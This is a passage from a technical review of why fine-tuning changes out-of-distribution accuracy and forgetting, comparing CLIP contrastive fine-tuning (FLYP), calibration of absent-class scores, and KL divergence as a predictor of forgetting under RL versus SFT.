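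Σᵢ −log [ exp(f(Iᵢ)·g(Tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(f(Iᵢ)·g(Tⱼ)/τ) ] + Σᵢ −log [ exp(f(Iᵢ)·g(Tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(f(Iⱼ)·g(Tᵢ)/τ) ]

The first sum is low when each image matches its own caption better than it matches the other captions in the batch. The second is low when each caption matches its own image better than it matches the other images. The number τ controls how much small differences matter.

Ordinary fine-tuning uses the cross-entropy loss. For an image with label y, it is

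−log [ exp(w_y·f(I)) / Σ_c exp(w_c·f(I)) ]

where w_c is the final layer's column for class c. Each image now competes against a fixed list of classes instead of the other captions in its batch.

In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022) kept the contrastive loss. Their method, FLYP, turns each label into a caption, such as "a photo of a small lemon", and continues to train both encoders. The finished model classifies images in the same way as zero-shot CLIP. These are their results for ViT-B/16:

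| Method | ImageNet (ID) | Five ImageNet shifts | iWildCam, OOD | FMoW, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 58.7 | 11.0 | 18.7 |
| Full fine-tuning, cross-entropy | 81.4 | 54.8 | 35.0 | 39.2 |
| LP-FT, cross-entropy | 81.8 | 60.5 | 34.7 | 40.4 |
| FLYP, contrastive | 82.6 | 60.2 | 35.6 | 41.3 |

Across the seven OOD test sets, FLYP averaged 4.2 points higher than full fine-tuning with cross-entropy. The gap averaged 5.4 points on the five ImageNet shifts, and was 2.1 on FMoW and 0.6 on iWildCam, where FLYP's margin of error was 1.2. So the contrastive loss helped most where fine-tuning with cross-entropy had lowered accuracy. On the ImageNet shifts, cross-entropy fine-tuning averaged 3.9 points below zero-shot CLIP, while FLYP averaged 1.5 points above it.

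But LP-FT did about as well on those shifts with the cross-entropy loss, so cross-entropy doesn't have to lower OOD accuracy, at least in this team's experiments. (LP-FT scored far below zero-shot CLIP in Nam and colleagues' runs.) FLYP also did better than full fine-tuning where there was no shift. On a dataset of flowers, full fine-tuning reached 90.4% ID accuracy, FLYP 97.7%, and LP-FT 97.9%. Some of FLYP's advantage on shifted data may come from fine-tuning that works better in general.

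### What makes FLYP work

FLYP differs from ordinary fine-tuning in several ways at once, so Goyal and colleagues changed them separately:

| Change to FLYP | Result |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss, still training both encoders | Much worse on ImageNet; on iWildCam, 2 points lower ID and 0.6 lower OOD |
| Contrastive loss, with the text encoder frozen | Worse on ImageNet; on iWildCam, 2.5 points lower ID and 1.3 lower OOD |
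| One caption template instead of 80 | No change on ImageNet |
| Ignoring captions that happen to be correct for another image | 1.3 points lower on tissue images with two classes |

The first two rows show that FLYP needs both the contrastive loss and a trainable text encoder. With the text encoder frozen, its OOD score on iWildCam would be about 34.3, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning.

The last row is the most surprising. When there are only two classes, many captions in a batch are identical, and the contrastive loss counts a correct caption as wrong if it belongs to a different image. Removing these false errors lowered accuracy, although it should have helped. Goyal and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning should match pre-training exactly, even where the pre-training loss seems wasteful. A 1.3-point difference on one ID test is weak evidence for that conclusion, and they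 say that why FLYP works is still an open question.

FLYP doesn't match pre-training exactly either, because its captions are class names in a template rather than text from the web. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), whose paper is also called *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, tested the effects of the loss and the data in a different setting. They trained CLIP ViT-B/32 on images with tiny alterations designed to fool it, to teach it to resist them. They measured its accuracy on unaltered images from 14 datasets, including pets, cars, food and satellite images.

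| Fine-tuning data | Loss | Average accuracy on the 14 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | – | 62.0 |
| ImageNet | Cross-entropy | 51.4 |
| ImageNet | Contrastive | 51.7 |
| Web images with their captions | Contrastive | 54.3 |

Changing the loss recovered only 0.3 points of a 10.7-point drop, while changing the data as well recovered another 2.6. Even with the original kind of data and loss, accuracy stayed well below the original CLIP's, probably in large part because of the altered images. In a version with extra penalties, training the text encoder too lowered accuracy from 55.8% to 53.8%, the opposite of what Goyal and colleagues found. This kind of training is unusual, and most of the 14 datasets measure forgetting instead of accuracy on shifted ImageNet images, so the experiment doesn't refute FLYP's results. But it suggests that the loss matters less, and the data more,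 than the paper's title implies.

### Models that keep their objective

If a mismatched objective were the main cause of the losses, models that keep their pre-training objective during fine-tuning should lose little accuracy. PaliGemma fits this prediction, since it writes text in both stages and its accuracy rose on all nine shifted VQA sets, but Huang and colleagues did not test whether the matching objective was the reason. One could test this directly by fine-tuning PaliGemma twice on the same DomainNet photographs, once to write class names as text and once with a new classifier, and comparing the two versions' accuracy on sketches and paintings.

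A change of training objective does not explain BASIC-L's loss. This image-text model lost 7.8 points on the five ImageNet shifts even though Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned it with its original objective.

Results from language models are even harder to explain by a change of objective. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-token loss as pre-training, although usually only on the answer and not the prompt. Yet more supervised fine-tuning left Chu and colleagues' navigation model almost unable to follow changed rules. Reinforcement learning changes the objective much more, by replacing that loss with a reward, and it improved the same model.

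The mismatched-objective explanation could be right about CLIP and still not apply to language models, because fine-tuning CLIP discards half of the network and nothing comparable happens to a language model. If so, it explains the effects of fine-tuning in only one family of models.

### Right ranking, wrong scores

Fine-tuning can also change which answers a model tends to give while leaving its knowledge intact. Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*. They took classifiers trained on many classes and fine-tuned them on images of only some of those classes, in a new style. In one experiment, they fine-tuned an ImageNet classifier on half of the classes in ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch, then tested it on all the classes in the same style.

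Averaged over the two datasets, fine-tuning raised accuracy on the classes in the fine-tuning data from 23.5% to 81.3% and lowered accuracy on the absent classes from 23.8% to 3.5%. When Mai and colleagues restricted the model's predictions to the absent classes, its accuracy on them improved early in fine-tuning and then stayed steady. The model could still tell these classes apart, so the drop seems to come from nearly always predicting a class from the fine-tuning data rather than from severe forgetting.

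The loss function explains why. For a training image with label y, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the score of any other class c is p_c, the probability the model gives to c. This probability is always positive, so each training image lowers the scores of all the absent classes. No image raises them, because an absent class is never the correct label. Mai and colleagues found that the final layer's weights for the absent classes all changed in nearly the same direction, which lowers their scores together and mostly preserves their order.

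The remedy is to add a constant γ to the score of each absent class:

prediction = the class c with the highest value of w_c·f(x) + γ·[c is absent]

where the bracket is 1 for absent classes and 0 for the rest. Suppose the fine-tuning data contained sketches of lemons and bananas but no strawberries or figs. These are invented scores after fine-tuning:

| Sketch | Lemon | Banana | Strawberry | Fig | Prediction with γ = 0 | Prediction with γ = 3 |
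|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry | 8 | 5 | 6 | 3 | Lemon | Strawberry |
| Lemon | 12 | 5 | 6 | 4 | Lemon | Lemon |

The model scores the strawberry sketch higher as a strawberry than as a fig, so it still distinguishes the two. With γ = 3, strawberry beats lemon by 9 to 8 on that sketch, and the model still labels the lemon sketch correctly, by 12 to 9. With γ = 7, the model would label the lemon sketch a strawberry, so too large a constant moves the errors to the other classes.

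Mai and colleagues tried two ways to choose γ without images of the absent classes. One measures the average gap in scores between the absent classes and the incorrect fine-tuning classes. The other splits the fine-tuning classes into two groups, treats one as absent and finds the γ that balances accuracy between them. They also report the γ that works best on the test data, which nobody could use to choose γ in practice. The table shows percentage accuracy on the absent classes. VTAB here means eight varied image datasets, and Office-Home contains everyday objects in four styles.

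| Model | ImageNet-R and Sketch | VTAB | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23.8 | 57.4 | 65.5 |
| Fine-tuned | 3.5 | 39.1 | 22.4 |
| Fine-tuned, γ from the score gap | 30.5 | 48.2 | 44.9 |
| Fine-tuned, γ from two groups | 54.0 | 67.8 | 63.1 |
| Fine-tuned, best γ on the test data | 47.6 | 62.8 | 66.9 |

The correction recovers much of the lost accuracy in every case, and on ImageNet-R and Sketch it raises accuracy far above the original level. The practical versions are less reliable than the version that chooses γ on test data. On VTAB, choosing γ from two groups lowered accuracy on the fine-tuning classes from 86.4% after fine-tuning to 47.1%, which is below the 59.3% measured before fine-tuning.

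### Features that improve

Mai and colleagues also tested the features separately from the final layer. They averaged the features of some labelled images from each class, then assigned each test image to the class whose average was nearest to its own features. On the ImageNet variants, accuracy on the absent classes rose from 32.5% with the original features to 50.5% with the fine-tuned ones. On Office-Home, it rose from 73.7% to 75.8%. Fine-tuning improved the features even for classes absent from the fine-tuning data, which is hard to reconcile with feature distortion as a general account of fine-tuning.

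Their explanation uses a small linear network with features z = Ux. After one training step on N images with learning rate η, the features of a new image x become

z − (η/N) Σᵢ (xᵢ·x) ∇ᵢ

where xᵢ is a training image and ∇ᵢ is the gradient of its loss with respect to its features. The more x overlaps with a training image, the more its features move in the same direction as that image's. If learning to read sketches of lemons requires roughly the same change as learning to read sketches of strawberries, training on lemons helps with both.

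The same equation covers Kumar and colleagues' theory of distortion, in which all the products xᵢ·x are zero for some parts of the OOD inputs, so the two papers don't contradict each other. Whether features improve or stop fitting the final layer depends on how much the new inputs overlap with the training data and whether both need the same change.

With SGD, these results held across a range of learning rates, but Adam and similar optimisers, which most CLIP experiments use, did noticeable damage unless the learning rate was small. Features also improved less when the absent classes were very different from the classes used in training, for example when the model trained only on dogs and the absent classes included televisions and trucks.

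More importantly, Mai and colleagues test images whose style is familiar from fine-tuning but whose classes were absent from it. When CLIP is fine-tuned on ImageNet photographs, the training data includes all 1,000 classes, and only the style of the test images is new. There are no absent classes to add γ to, so this correction can't recover the 12 points that CLIP loses on ImageNet-R.

The idea applies better to language models. Lin and colleagues' Sokoban models still solved the puzzle but wrote "up" when instructed to write a number. Numbers were never the right answer during fine-tuning, so training would have lowered their probability, as it does for an absent class. Blocking the old move names when the model answers would test this. If accuracy recovered, the problem would be biased outputs. If the model wrote the wrong numbers, it would also have failed to connect the numbers with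 the moves.

Biased outputs can also produce gains, as when LLaVA learned to give the one-word answers that VQAv2 requires. Such gains carry over to OOD data if the OOD test requires the same kind of answer.

### How far the predictions move

A third possibility is that a model forgets more the further its predictions move from where they started. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard way to measure this distance. If π₀ is the original model and π the fine-tuned one, their divergence on a prompt x is

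KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_y π₀(y | x) ln [ π₀(y | x) / π(y | x) ]

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability. Suppose the original model gives each of two answers a probability of 50%. If fine-tuning changes this to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51. If it changes it to 99% and 1%, the divergence is 1.61. The measure is especially sensitive to answers that the original model considered likely and the new one almost rules out.

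Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that KL divergence on the new task predicts how much a model forgets on old ones. An engineer could therefore monitor forgetting without tests for everything the model used to do.

Their most controlled experiment uses a small network that first learned to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even and to identify the item of clothing in a picture. They then trained it on the digits alone and measured its accuracy on clothing. For an even digit, any of the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 counted as correct, so the network could solve the task perfectly in many ways. One version of SFT labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another chose at random between two labels for even digits and two for odd digits. RL rewarded any correct label.

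They trained the network hundreds of times with each method and then fitted a curve to forgetting as a function of each measure of change. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains:

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original to fine-tuned | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, fine-tuned to original | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed differences in probability) | 0.80 |
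| Change in internal activations, two measures | 0.52–0.55 |
| Change in weights, three measures | 0.34–0.58 |

SFT and RL fell on the same curve, so the method seemed to matter only through how far it moved the network. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by constructing SFT labels that solve the task with the smallest possible KL divergence from the original network. In effect, these labels keep the network's relative preferences among the correct answers. Training on them with SFT caused even less forgetting than RL, which is strong evidence that RL's usual advantage does not come from the algorithm itself.

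The activations and weights were much worse predictors of forgetting. That fits Nam and colleagues' results for CLIP, where penalizing changes to the outputs worked much better than penalizing changes to the weights. But in the FLYP experiments, a weight penalty raised accuracy on the ImageNet shifts from 54.8% to 57.9%.

### Why RL moves less

RL trains a model on answers it writes itself, so it mostly makes existing answers more or less likely. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in a quarter of its attempts. The smallest change that makes it always correct, measured by KL divergence from the new model to the original, is to drop the wrong answers and keep the correct ones in their existing proportions. That divergence is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. SFT on someone else's answers can require a far larger change, because the original model might almost never write them.

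Shenfeld and colleagues prove that a basic form of RL converges to this nearest solution, but only under assumptions that neural networks don't generally meet. In experiments on mathematics, science questions and software tools, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned each new task through RL while its scores on older benchmarks stayed nearly unchanged. SFT lowered those scores. Larger models, with 7 and 14 billion weights, showed the same trade-off on the science questions.

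KL divergence also predicted forgetting in the language models, with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates. They say they don't know why a larger KL divergence on one task should harm performance on others, so for now this is a correlation supported by one good controlled test, not a full explanation.

### A weaker correlation

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found in *Retaining by Doing* that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, but their results for KL divergence are less clear-cut. They trained models on following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown and measured the average drop on other tasks. They compared SFT on correct answers from the original model, SFT on answers from a much larger model, and RL.

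| Model and task | SFT, own answers: KL | Drop | SFT, larger model's answers: KL | Drop | RL: KL | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | 52.4 | 6.9 | 61.1 | 26.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 39.3 | 34.6 | 48.4 | 28.9 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | 796.7 | 25.3 | 1,254.7 | 24.2 | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, IFEval | 25.0 | 3.0 | 47.8 | 6.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
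| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 | 14.0 | 9.2 | 11.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 | 19.5 | 846.6 | 29.5 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

Across all 18 runs, the correlation between KL divergence and the drop was 0.52. Its square is 0.27, so a straight line explains 27% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues' 0.96 is already a share of variation explained, so the comparison is between 27% and 96%.

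However, the overall correlation somewhat understates the support for the KL explanation, because it pools all three tasks, and divergences on Countdown are often more than ten times as large as on the other two. Calculated separately for each task from the same table, the correlation is 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown. Each correlation is based on only six runs, but they suggest that KL divergence works reasonably well within a task but badly across tasks.

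Even within a task, the divergence mostly separates RL from SFT. Between the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger divergence caused the larger drop in only two of six comparisons. On MMLU, Qwen lost 14 points with a divergence of 3.0, while Llama lost almost nothing after RL with a divergence of 4.1. Chen and colleagues estimated each divergence from 100 examples, so some of this could be noise.

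In theory, SFT on the original model's own correct answers should move the model very little, because those answers are the nearest solution to aim for. Instead, it produced large divergences and drops of up to 34.6 points. The model may have become too certain of a few fixed answers to each question by training on them repeatedly. When Chen and colleagues generated new answers at the start of every pass through the data, SFT caused little or no forgetting. They conclude that training on answers from the model's *current* version is what protects it.

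They also use a simulation to illustrate why this might happen. One peak of a probability curve represents old knowledge, and another represents the new task. If the model can form only one peak, SFT causes slightly less forgetting than RL. If it can form two, RL moves the second peak and leaves the first almost unchanged, while SFT takes probability from the first. RL also causes forgetting when the new task is very far from what the model already does.

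Some of the drops in these experiments may again come from the form of the replies. After SFT on Countdown, the larger Llama-3.1-8B won 0% of comparisons on a test of ordinary conversation, down from 41.6%. A model that had learned to answer every message as if it were a number puzzle would score about that low even if it had lost little knowledge.

### Distance and direction

KL divergence measures how much fine-tuning changes a model's predictions but not whether the change improves them, so a larger divergence doesn't always mean more harm. Fine-tuning on satellite images must have changed CLIP's predictions a great deal, yet its OOD accuracy rose sharply. Ren and colleagues' Qwen3-14B also changed a lot when it learned to reason at length, and it improved in other subjects.

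The distance explanation works better if it covers only the losses, and it could then be combined with headroom. Distance may largely determine what share of its correct answers a model loses, while the fine-tuning data and their similarity to the test determine what share of its errors it corrects. A large move would then help on satellite images, where CLIP starts out weak, but could lower accuracy on ImageNet-R, where it starts out strong. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why a high learning rate hurts CLIP on the ImageNet shifts without hurting its ImageNet accuracy.

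### Comparing the explanations

The table compares the explanations with the main observations. "Silent" means that an explanation doesn't predict the result either way. The table uses "biased outputs" broadly, to include changes in the form of an answer, and extends "distance moved" from an explanation of forgetting to one of OOD accuracy.

| Observation | Headroom | Feature distortion | Mismatched objective | Biased outputs | Distance moved |
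|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP loses accuracy on ImageNet-R after training on ImageNet | Predicted | Predicted, but not by the theorem | Predicted | Silent | Predicted |
| The same model gains on ImageNet-V2 | Silent | Predicted | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| CLIP gains on satellite and wildlife images | Predicted | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Linear probes on CLIP lose more than full fine-tuning in Nam and colleagues' runs | Silent | Contradicted | Silent | Silent | Silent |
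| BASIC-L loses accuracy with its original objective | Predicted | Silent | Contradicted | Silent | Silent |
| PaliGemma gains on shifted VQA sets | Predicted | Silent | Predicted | Predicted | Silent |
| Language models keep following old rules | Silent | Silent | Contradicted | Predicted | Silent |
| RL forgets less than SFT | Silent | Silent | Contradicted | Silent | Predicted |
| Higher learning rates cost CLIP more OOD accuracy | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Predicted |

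Nothing here contradicts the headroom explanation, partly because it makes few precise predictions. It covers when a loss is possible but not what causes it, so it can be true alongside any of the other explanations. The same applies to the distance-moved explanation, which makes no prediction about most of the gains.

One experiment could distinguish between most of these explanations. Researchers would start with a CLIP model whose pre-training data is public and fine-tune copies of it on DomainNet photographs from half of the classes. They would train some copies with the contrastive loss and others with cross-entropy, at several learning rates, and save checkpoints throughout. They would then compare checkpoints that have the same ID accuracy and the same KL divergence from the original model, calculated over the same list of class names.

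Among copies that have moved equally far, those trained with cross-entropy should do worse on sketches if the objective itself matters, but no worse if only distance matters. Testing the absent classes with and without γ would show how much of their loss comes from biased scores. Classifying sketches by the nearest class average would show whether the features got worse, without relying on the final layer. Repeating all of this with a CLIP model pre-trained without sketches would show how the results change when the model has much less accuracy on sketches to lose.
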